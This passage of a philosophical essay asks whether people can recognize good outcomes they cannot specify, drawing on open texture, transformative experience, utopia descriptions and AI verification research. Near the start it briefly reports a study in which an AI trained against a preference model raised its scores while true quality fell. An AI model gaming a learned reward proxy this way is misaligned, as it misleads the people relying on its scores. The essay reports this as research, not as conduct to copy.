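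Checking becomes less reliable if whoever produces the candidates learns what the checker likes. The same paper cites a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues, in which an AI system was trained against a fixed model of what people prefer. The model's scores kept rising, while the quality they were supposed to measure rose at first and then fell. The songwriter's bandmate could cause the same problem without meaning to. If he notices that she accepts anything that sounds like her favorite record, he will bring her more of it, and her acceptances will become a worse guide to what is right for the song.

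### How well do AI models check answers?

Wei proposed what he calls *verifier's law*, that the ease of training an AI system to do a task is proportional to how easily people can verify the results. He predicted that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. The best tasks for this have five properties:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking a solution takes only seconds;
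- it is possible to check many solutions at once;
- the check closely tracks how good the solution is;
- it is possible to rank solutions, and not just pass or fail them.

The songwriter's task has the second property and some of the fifth. It lacks the others because hardly anyone else has an opinion about her ending, she can listen to only one ending at a time, and an out-of-tune string could change her verdict. Wei notes that people can make a task easier to check by preparing in advance. They can write tests for software, for example, or an answer key for a math contest, though whoever writes the key has to know the answers.

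Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught language models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and found that the models could recognize a fact before they could produce it. The models also retained the ability to recognize facts longer than the ability to produce them when they went on to learn other things. The study covered only factual knowledge. It distinguished this from gaps between recognizing and producing answers in computation and aesthetic judgment, and noted that aesthetic results are hard to measure objectively.

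They also asked OpenAI's GPT 5.4 for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013. It was correct 50% of the time. When they proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones.

These percentages aren't directly comparable, even though they seem to clearly favor recognition. Random guessing would get half of the yes-or-no questions right but would almost never produce a correct score. Suppose we gave the model one correct score and 99 incorrect ones, and it judged them as accurately as it did in the test. It would accept the correct score 80% of the time, along with about 12 incorrect ones. Only about one in 16 accepted scores would be correct, so asking the model for the score directly would work much better. A model can therefore be better at checking answers than at producing them and still be unable to find the correct answer by checking.

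Models can also accept too much. When Davidson and colleagues replaced an invented fact with an updated one, the models began to produce the new answer but still accepted the old one too. If a songwriter's taste changed like this, she would write endings that fit her new taste but also accept endings that fit only her old one.

In *Hard2Verify* (2025), models checked each step of their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems, and human experts decided which steps were correct. On all but a few problems, the models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. A model that approved every step would get the same score for checking as for solving, so the gap shows only that the models checked better than they would have by approving everything.

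Other results conflict. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) reports that models typically do better when they pick from several of their own answers than when they just answer. But *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) finds that models gain little from checking their own solutions, and that better solvers are generally better checkers. It also finds that checking helps less when the checker tends to produce the same solutions as the solver. This makes sense, because whatever led a model to make a mistake may well lead it to approve the mistake. The songwriter's ear and her habits at the piano likewise come from the same records, so a friend who grew up on different music might catch things she can't.

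Most of these tests had correct answers that researchers could check against. They therefore show that the ability to recognize a correct answer can differ from the ability to produce one, but not whether anyone can accurately recognize a right ending.

### Two hundred open drawers

The usual way to train an AI agent is to write a formula that rewards it for success, which amounts to giving it a criterion. In *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021) tested whether examples of success could replace the formula. They gave simulated robot arms 200 examples of each finished task. For opening a drawer, the examples showed an open drawer but not how to open it.

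An agent trained this way learns to estimate how likely an action is to lead to success later. It gives high scores to the examples themselves and scores other situations partly by how promising the next situation looks, so high scores gradually spread backward from the open drawer to the movements that lead there. This gives the agent the guidance that was missing in the maze. It learned several tasks that earlier methods made no progress on, including using a hammer to drive in a nail. In another test, the arm successfully reached an object whose size changed between attempts, even though it couldn't reproduce any of its examples exactly.

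So an agent can pursue a goal without a stated criterion, and can reach outcomes that differ from every example it has seen. This is evidence that a search without a criterion need not be aimless. As Eysenbach and colleagues point out, people can find examples of success for a task without knowing how to do it.

However, the examples alone aren't enough to determine what counts as success. Suppose a person tidies a room many times and saves 200 photographs of successful results, 150 with the toys on a shelf and 50 with them in a box. If she tried the shelf 150 times and the box 500 times, the shelf always worked and the box worked one time in ten. If she tried the shelf 1,500 times and the box 50 times, it was the other way around. The photographs would be the same in both cases, so they can't show which arrangement counts as tidier.

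An agent that learns from such examples has to assume something about how often the person tried each thing. The examples don't show this, so the designers choose the assumption. A common one is that she encountered each situation about as often as the agent does. If she usually puts things away at eye level and the robot works near the floor, the robot may then wrongly conclude that high shelves are better than low ones. Eysenbach and colleagues also consider a more cautious approach, which prepares for the worst possible assumption and leads the agent to aim for many of the examples instead of only the easiest.

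The designers also knew what they wanted. The robot tasks already came with formulas for success, which Eysenbach and colleagues hid from the agent and used to grade it. If someone fooled an arm's camera with a photograph of an open drawer, the agent might treat the task as finished, but the formula would show that the drawer was still shut. The songwriter has no examples of right endings for her song, and no formula for one exists. If she accepts an ending that only seems right, something other than a formula has to make that a mistake, such as her judgments after hearing the song again.

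## Can people recognize a good outcome of a kind no one has seen?

Every ending the songwriter has judged so far has been eight notes long. Now her bandmate suggests that she stop singing before the last eight notes and let listeners finish the melody in their heads. Neither of them has heard a song end like this. Her stated criteria don't help her judge it, since silence can't strain her voice or clash with the chords. She might say that this is what she has been looking for all week, or that it isn't an ending at all.

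Her judgment could fail here in several ways. The way she has used the word "ending" may not determine whether a silence counts as one. If her bandmate only describes the idea, she has to judge his description instead of the song. And a year of playing the song this way may change her taste, so that she comes to love the silence even if it was a bad idea to begin with.

### The cat next door

In "Verifiability" (1945), Friedrich Waismann imagined going into the next room to check for a cat. He sees one, pats it and gets it to purr. Later the animal grows gigantic, or dies and comes back to life. Waismann asked whether he should say that it was a cat with extraordinary properties or that a new species had come into being. Nobody has ever needed to decide this, so the way people use the word "cat" doesn't determine the answer.

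Waismann called this feature of concepts *open texture*. Shapiro and Roberts (2019) define it more exactly in *Open Texture and Analyticity*. A word has open texture if there could be something to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, because neither the word's established use nor the facts about the thing settle the matter.

This is different from vagueness. People already hesitate over which colors are pink, and they could stop hesitating by adopting a rule. Shapiro and Roberts suggest, for example, that people could agree to call a man tall if his height is at least 1.835 meters. But nobody can write a rule for every case that might come up. Waismann, quoted in Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart*, says there is always a possibility, "however faint", that we have overlooked something relevant to how we should use a word.

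Open texture is also different from ignorance, though *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticizes Waismann for not separating the two well enough. Someone can find out whether the animal next door is a clever machine by opening it up. But if people knew everything about the giant animal and still couldn't say whether it was a cat, further investigation wouldn't help.

J. L. Austin gave a similar example in "Other Minds" (1946). According to Oxford University Press' *J. L. Austin, “Other Minds,” and the goldfinch*, he had come back from wartime intelligence work hoping that philosophers would focus on specific examples. In his example, a man says there is a goldfinch in the garden and that he can tell by its red head. Austin thought someone could fairly object that woodpeckers have red heads too, but that the man didn't have to rule out every imaginable possibility. "Enough is enough,"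 he wrote. Austin then supposed that the goldfinch explodes or quotes Virginia Woolf. He said we wouldn't know what to say, rather than conclude that we had been wrong to call it a goldfinch.

The man could always tell goldfinches from other garden birds, but that skill didn't prepare him for a bird that explodes. Waismann and Austin can accept that past use of a word settles nearly all the cases people meet, whereas Kripke's skeptic doubts that it settles even an ordinary sum. The songwriter may likewise be excellent at judging melodies but have no basis for judging a silence.

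### Wanting to be a mother

Shapiro and Roberts also quote a more realistic example than giant cats and talking birds, from Simon Blackburn's *Oxford Dictionary of Philosophy*. People once took it for granted that the woman who produced the egg also carried the child. Doctors can now use one woman's egg for another woman's pregnancy, and a third woman may bring the child up. Blackburn thinks it is fruitless to ask which of them is the "real" mother, because the word was never suited to making that distinction.

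Suppose a woman has always wanted to be a mother, and her doctor offers to have someone else carry a baby conceived from her egg. She can't tell from the word "mother" whether this is what she wanted, but she may be able to work it out by asking what she was hoping for. If she mainly wanted to bring up a child, the offer would give her that. Purposes can settle cases that words leave open, much as Fiona's plans for dinner ruled out the minnow. Shapiro and Roberts similarly point out that cooks classify tomatoes with lettuce, while biologists classify them with oranges.

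However, she may find that she never preferred one part of motherhood to another, because it had never occurred to her that she could have one without the other. Her goal would then have open texture too. Other people could respond by broadening the word "mother", giving it two senses or coining terms like "gestational mother". She would then know how to describe the baby's arrival, but not whether she had got what she wanted.

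Scientists can sometimes settle whether a word applies to a strange case. Waismann imagined a metal that passes every chemical test for gold but gives off a new kind of radiation. Many philosophers would say that people use "gold" for whatever shares the underlying nature of familiar samples, so a chemist could find out whether the metal was gold. Shapiro and Roberts don't take a side, but they point out that it is hard to say which words work this way. "Just" and "right ending" don't seem to, since nobody expects an experiment to show whether a silence can end a song.

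### The islanders and the airplane

Austin's speaker notices that he doesn't know what to say, but in "Predicate Meets Property" (1982), the philosopher Mark Wilson described people who wouldn't notice. They live on an isolated island where the only things that fly are birds. They would call an airplane a bird if they first saw it flying overhead, but not if they first came across it after it had crashed. *Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* has a version in which an islander sees the wreck from a distance and takes it for a house.

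*We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards* (Jackman, 1999) follows an islander, Edwin, through two possible histories. Edwin calls the creatures he sees "aves". He believes that only aves can fly and that all aves are alive, and both are true of everything on the island.

- In one history, Edwin first sees a plane in the sky and calls it an ave. When it lands, he finds that it isn't alive, so he gives up his belief that all aves are living things. He says that he always meant "flying thing".
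- In the other, he first sees a plane on the ground and says that it isn't an ave. When it takes off, he gives up his belief that only aves can fly. He says that he always meant "bird".

In both histories, Edwin is confident and doesn't think he has changed the meaning of the word. But his past is exactly the same in both, so his feeling that he had always meant "flying thing" can't come from a fact about his past that favors "flying thing" over "bird".

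This should worry anyone who expects to say, "That's what I was looking for all along." Suppose the songwriter's band is playing the unfinished song when the power fails just before the last eight notes. The audience is rapt, and she decides on the spot that the song should end there, in silence. If her bandmate had first suggested the silence on a dull day, after sixty rejected melodies, she might have thought he was giving up. In each case she would feel sure that her verdict followed from what she had always wanted. Her recognition would be real, because the silence would strike her as right or wrong without effort, but her verdict would depend on how she first encountered it.

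Taxonomists have been in much the same position. Jackman describes how naturalists introduced the name "Grant's zebra" in about 1820 for zebras in Kenya, and a few years later gave a different name to zebras in what is now Zimbabwe. They learned only afterward that the two kinds interbreed and gradually blend into each other. Jackman thinks that if they had explored the region in between first, they would probably have used "Grant's zebra" for the whole species. "Grant's zebra has striped feet" would then have been false, because the zebras in Zimbabwe don't have striped feet.

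### What did Edwin mean before the plane?

Jackman argues that later use can settle what a word meant earlier. This doesn't require the future to act on the past. If a man buys a lottery ticket on Monday and it wins on Friday, he bought the winning ticket on Monday, though nothing that day settled which ticket would win. Jackman adds that later use can settle an earlier meaning only if it preserves enough of what earlier speakers firmly believed and no rival use preserves much more. English speakers once used "girl" for boys too, but the narrower modern use doesn't show that those speakers were making a mistake.

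According to Jackman, Wilson preferred a different account, in which "ave" refers partly to birds and partly to flying things before the plane arrives. "Some aves are tasty" is true on either reading, and "Aves live only on this island" is false on either. "All aves lay eggs" is true of birds but not of all flying things, so it is neither true nor false until the islanders' use of the word changes.

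*Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* objects that, on Jackman's view, Edwin could feel he had meant the same thing all along only if he had some stable, unconscious belief about aves. That belief would already have to cover planes, which Edwin had no way to foresee. Jackman doesn't seem to need this belief, because he can say that when Edwin first sees the plane, one way of using the word is so obvious that he never considers another. This would explain why Edwin has the feeling, but it wouldn't show that the feeling is accurate. Jackman relies heavily on people's habit of saying what they "always meant", and that habit supports his view less if circumstances alone can produce it.

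The two accounts agree that nothing the songwriter could have learned about herself last week would have told her whether she wanted a silence, and that is the important point for someone with a goal. Her goal can still have plenty of content. For example, it may firmly rule out the growl on her lowest note, just as "Aves live only on this island" is false whichever way Edwin goes.

Jackman's view also has a consequence for shared goals. If half the islanders first see a plane in the air and the other half find one on the ground, he says, neither group is entitled to say what their ancestors meant by "ave". Similarly, two political parties might inherit the ideal of a just society from the same founders, but one might take it to mean equal wealth and the other equal opportunity. If both interpretations fit what the founders believed, neither party's confidence shows that the founders would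 have recognized its society as the just one.

A verdict can also depend on order because the person lacks information, rather than because the concept has a gap. Edwin, for example, might have mistaken the plane for something alive when he saw it from a distance. To find out, someone could show him a film of the plane taking off, flying and landing, and of mechanics taking an engine apart, and then ask him what it is. If he gave the same firm answer whatever order the scenes came in, at least one of his original verdicts would have been due to missing information. If he hesitated, or if his answer still depended on the order of the scenes, his concept probably left the case open.

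The mayor who wants a just and lively city could use the same test. She may think the strange housing lottery is just if she first sees it give a cleaner's family a house above the harbor, but unjust if she first sees it move an old man out of the house where he raised his children. She should look at both cases before making up her mind. If her verdict still depends on which case she saw first, more looking may not help, and she will have to decide what she wants justice to require.

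### A society on paper

She can at least visit the city with the lottery, but people who want a society that doesn't exist yet have only descriptions of it, and most people dislike those descriptions.

Karnofsky, in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* (2021), looked for descriptions of a world much better than the present one and asked several hundred people to rate the most appealing ones he could find, along with some he wrote himself. None averaged as high as 4 on a five-point scale. He blames three features of such descriptions:

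- They sound *dull*, because they leave out the conflict and difficulty that give people something to hope for, laugh about or overcome together.
- They sound *homogeneous*, because it is hard to describe a world of people who all live differently.
- They sound *alien*, because people value many things about their present lives that they can't easily name, and an invented world seems to lack them.

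Karnofsky had this reaction himself to a summary of *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's 1948 novel about an ideal community. Its members work four hours a day and spend the rest of their time on art, chess, tennis and whatever else they enjoy. Each sentence of the summary sounded to him like an improvement for most people, but together they made him imagine fake smiles and a vague pressure not to complain. He concludes that utopias are hard to describe, not that they would be bad to live in.

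If he is right, disliking a description should hardly change anyone's opinion of the place. Suppose half of the societies people describe would be good to live in, and readers dislike 90% of the descriptions of bad societies and 80% of the descriptions of good ones. A reader who dislikes a description should then lower her probability that the society is good from 50% to only 47%. If readers disliked just 20% of the descriptions of good societies, she should lower it to about 18%. How strong the evidence from a bad reaction is therefore depends on how people react to descriptions of good places. Karnofsky's survey can't show this, because nobody has lived in any of the places he asked about.

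Karnofsky does suggest a way to find out. He thinks a description of today's world would sound like a horrible dystopia to most people who lived a thousand years ago, although he believes today's world is probably much better on the whole. Psychologists could run a modern version by choosing a town whose residents love it and describing it, unnamed and in the flat style used for utopias, to people who have never been there. If readers recoiled from the town, that would be good evidence that descriptions are to blame. But Karnofsky's example has a weakness, because the people who think today's world is better grew up in it. Someone from the year 1000 who spent a decade here might love modern dentistry and still find us as lonely as the description made us sound.

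It also matters which part of a description people dislike. A page about one ordinary day can make a varied place sound uniform, so readers who object to the uniformity may be objecting only to how the place was described. But Walden Two's taboo against personal expressions of thanks is a rule of the community, so someone who would hate living under it has learned something about the place itself.

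A utopia can also average less than 4 even if some people love it. Suppose there are five utopias, and each is rated 5 by a different fifth of the public and 3 by everyone else. Each averages only 3.4, yet everyone loves one of them. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that no single society could suit everyone, and he asked readers to imagine one that would be best for Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and Yogi Berra. His own utopia was a framework in which people could form different communities and leave the ones they didn't like.

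The most popular description in Karnofsky's survey similarly let people do whatever they wanted as long as they didn't interfere with anyone else, but it also included the sentence "Everyone feels happy, wealthy, and fulfilled". Readers who approve of that sentence approve of a result without learning what would produce it. If the songwriter's bandmate described an ending to her as "the one that will sound right to you", she would agree that she wanted it but learn nothing about it. If he told her instead that the melody goes up four semitones, drops by seven and stops, she would learn a good deal about the ending but might not be able to tell whether she would like it.

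Karnofsky notices much the same dilemma. An abstract description of a society is hard to picture, and a detailed one starts to sound dull, uniform and strange. The songwriter can get around this problem by playing the notes. She learned to judge endings by hearing them, so it isn't surprising that she judges them badly on paper. People who learned to judge societies by living in them may be no better at judging a summary of one.

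### Choosing a life before living it

Living in a society or hearing a new kind of music may also change what a person likes. The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses changes of this kind in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if it teaches someone what something is like and she couldn't have learned this without having the experience. Tasting a durian for the first time is a small example. An experience is *personally transformative* if it changes what the person fundamentally cares about. Paul thinks having a child can do both, and gives roughly the following argument about the choice to have one:

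1. To choose rationally in the usual way, a person considers how much she would value each possible outcome and how likely each is, and picks the option with the highest expected value.
2. How much she would value having a child depends largely on what it would be like for her.
3. She can't know what it would be like until she has one.
4. So she can't work out beforehand how much she would value it.
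5. Having the child may also change what she values, and then it is unclear whether she should go by her values now or the ones she will have later.
6. So she can't make this choice rationally by imagining each life and picking the one she would value most.

Paul thinks a person can still choose to have a child because she wants to discover what that life is like and who she will become, whether or not she ends up happier. But if Paul's argument works, "I'll know it when I see it" is poor advice for such choices. The songwriter can reject an ending after hearing it once, but by the time a parent recognizes that this isn't the life she wanted, she already has the child.

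The fourth step is probably the weakest. Someone who has never tasted a durian can't know what it is like, but if five friends who share her tastes in food all spat it out, she has good reason to think she would hate it. Elizabeth Harman and other philosophers have replied to Paul that parents can tell other people a lot about how good it is to have a child, even if they can't convey what it is like.

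Paul would answer that the person can't tell which parents she would resemble. Paul also imagines someone whose friends have all become vampires. They tell her that they love it, and that she can't understand how wonderful it is while she is human. Their enthusiasm wouldn't help her much if becoming a vampire makes everyone enthusiastic about being one, whether or not it is a good life. Like a bad reaction to a utopia, a good review is informative only if the reviewer would have reacted differently to something worse.

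Richard Pettigrew has replied that people can treat their future values as something they are uncertain about. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 60% chance that she would value having a child at 100 and a 40% chance that she would value it at −50. The expected value is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−50) = 40. If she values remaining childless at 30, she should have the child. She can calculate this without imagining being a parent, but she needs evidence for the 60%.

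She can get that evidence about parenthood by asking parents. But nobody has lived in a fully just society, so she can't ask anyone what it is like or how it changed them. These two replies work much better for experiences that are new to one person than for outcomes that are new to everyone. She could still assign probabilities to her reactions to a fully just society, but she would have to base them on less just societies, and the more the new one differed from those, the less she could learn from them.

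In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew also addresses whose values to use, proposing that a person take a weighted average of her values at different times. Suppose a woman is considering joining a convent. She now values that life at −10, but she knows that as a nun she would value it at 80. If she doesn't join, she will go on valuing her ordinary life at 30. If she gives her future values a weight of *w* and her present values a weight of 1 − *w*, the convent scores 80*w* − 10(1 − *w*), or 90*w* − 10. This is more than 30 only if *w* is greater than about 0.44. Pettigrew doesn't think everyone has to use the same weights, so two women with the same present and future values could reasonably choose differently because they chose different values of *w*. The calculation doesn't determine which value either of them should use.

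### Learning to like a symphony

Agnes Callard thinks Paul's examples make change look too much like a leap. In *Aspiration* (2018), she argues that people usually come to value something new gradually, and that they can work toward this change on purpose. She uses *aspirant* to mean a person who is trying to acquire a value they only partly grasp.

One of her examples is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to love classical music. She still finds symphonies long and boring, and may have to promise herself a treat to stay awake to the end of one. If she falls asleep, she blames herself rather than the symphony. Someone who took the class only for an easy grade would be satisfied with the grade, but if a good grade were all this student got, she would feel that she had missed what she came for, even though she can't yet say what that is.

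Callard calls the student's reasons *proleptic*, meaning that they anticipate a value she will understand properly only later. The student can't fully explain why a symphony is worth listening to, and she knows she can't. Callard thinks she is still acting rationally, because she is trying to see something and can tell that she doesn't see it yet. In Callard's view, the student is trying to live up to the listener she hopes to become, who will be better able to say what the classes were for.

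This is a plausible account of a person whose goal is ahead of her understanding, and it may describe many people who want a just society. But the student has some reason to believe the symphony has something for her to hear, because other people have loved it for generations and her teacher can point out what she is missing. The songwriter has no such reason to blame herself if she doesn't enjoy the silence. Perhaps it is subtle and a better listener would love it, but it may also just be a gap at the end of a song. If she treats every failure to enjoy something as a fault in herself, she could train herself to put up with anything.

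### Learning or merely changing

A man could also come to love the symphony by taking a pill that makes him love whatever is playing. By June, he and the student would both love it, and both would be sure that they had been missing something in September. But the pill would have made him just as sure about any other sound, such as the noise of a vacuum cleaner.

Other people could check several differences between them. She can now hear the oboe pick up a tune that the violins have dropped, and anyone who reads music can look at the score to see whether she is right. She can explain what she used to miss, perhaps by playing the tune on its own and then asking a beginner to listen for it. She still finds some symphonies boring, which suggests that she is responding to the music and not just to having spent a year in the class.

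These are good signs that she has learned something about the symphony, but they don't quite show she has learned that it is worth loving. A man who collects bottle caps may be able to prove that he can tell apart a thousand kinds that look identical to everyone else. It doesn't follow that the rest of us are missing something wonderful. He has certainly learned about bottle caps, but careful observation of his skill won't settle whether he has also discovered a value or just acquired an interest.

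John Stuart Mill suggested in *Utilitarianism* (1861) comparing two pleasures by asking people who know both. This would disqualify the beginner, who has hardly heard the symphony, and the man with the pill, who can no longer judge it freely. But somebody who has spent twenty years learning to love one kind of life may remember the other badly. The nun might say she knows both lives but remember only the restless last year before she joined the convent.

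So whether the earlier or the later person is the better judge depends partly on the question. In September, the music student wanted to become someone whose ear she could trust more than her own. When she says in June that she got what she wanted, she is giving the verdict her earlier self asked for. The songwriter only wanted an ending for her song. If she has grown fond of the silence after a year of concerts, she may be right to keep it, but that doesn't show it was the ending she was looking for at the piano.

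People can also be glad of a result that wasn't the best one, as Harman discussed in 2009. A teenager who has a baby may love her son so much that she can't wish she had waited, even though waiting would have been the better decision. Her gladness comes from her love for him, and she would probably have loved a child born ten years later just as much.

This is a serious problem for judging a society by asking the people who live in it. Children brought up in Walden Two would probably approve of it, and so do most of the people in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose government has engineered them to. Karnofsky thinks Huxley's book is disturbing mostly because of the uniformity and the lack of conflict. But even without those features, the citizens' contentment would be poor evidence that their society was good, since the government would have made them content with whatever it chose.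 Their approval would be more convincing if they had lived elsewhere, could read the society's critics and were free to leave, as in Nozick's framework. Even then, some would stay mainly because their friends were there.

### How far can recognition reach?

People recognize things they have never seen, such as the new dot patterns, and they can judge how close a snack comes to an ideal that no snack reaches. But the exemplar formula also gave an almost certain answer about a note far too low for the songwriter to sing, so confidence isn't a reliable sign that someone's judgment still applies.

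Extensions like these are safest when the new case continues a change that people have already judged and they know why they want more of it. A mayor who has seen bribery fall from a hundred cases a year to ten can be fairly sure that none would be better still, because each case wronged somebody. She can be less sure about a city that has no courts because nobody there ever quarrels. That city differs in kind from what she has seen, and she can't tell from what she knows about courts whether the quiet comes from kindness or fear. Even a further step in the same direction can create a new problem. A warmer jacket is better in the snow until it is too bulky to walk in.

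Someone judging a new kind of case can also check whether her verdict depends on how she came to the case. The songwriter could play the silent ending and a sung one, in different orders, to friends who weren't there when the power failed. If they liked the silence in either order and could hear what it did for the last line, she would have better evidence than her own excitement that night.

Austin's speaker, who doesn't know what to call the exploding goldfinch, is in some ways a better judge than Edwin, who is sure immediately. But the "don't know" experiment suggested that people may not notice when they have reached the limits of a concept, so a person who feels no hesitation can't assume that she is still within those limits.

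If the mayor can't tell in advance whether a change will be good, she can make changes she can undo. She could try the housing lottery in one district for five years, write down beforehand what would count against it, and ask both people who stayed and people who moved away what they think. The band could leave the silence in for ten concerts and then sing an ending for ten. Small steps are still risky. If each of twenty changes independently has a 95% chance of being an improvement, the chance that all twenty are improvements is only about 36%. The mayor's standards may also shift, so that by the twentieth change she no longer sees what was wrong with the third. It would help her to keep listening to people who remember how the city was before, even if they are only sometimes right about it.
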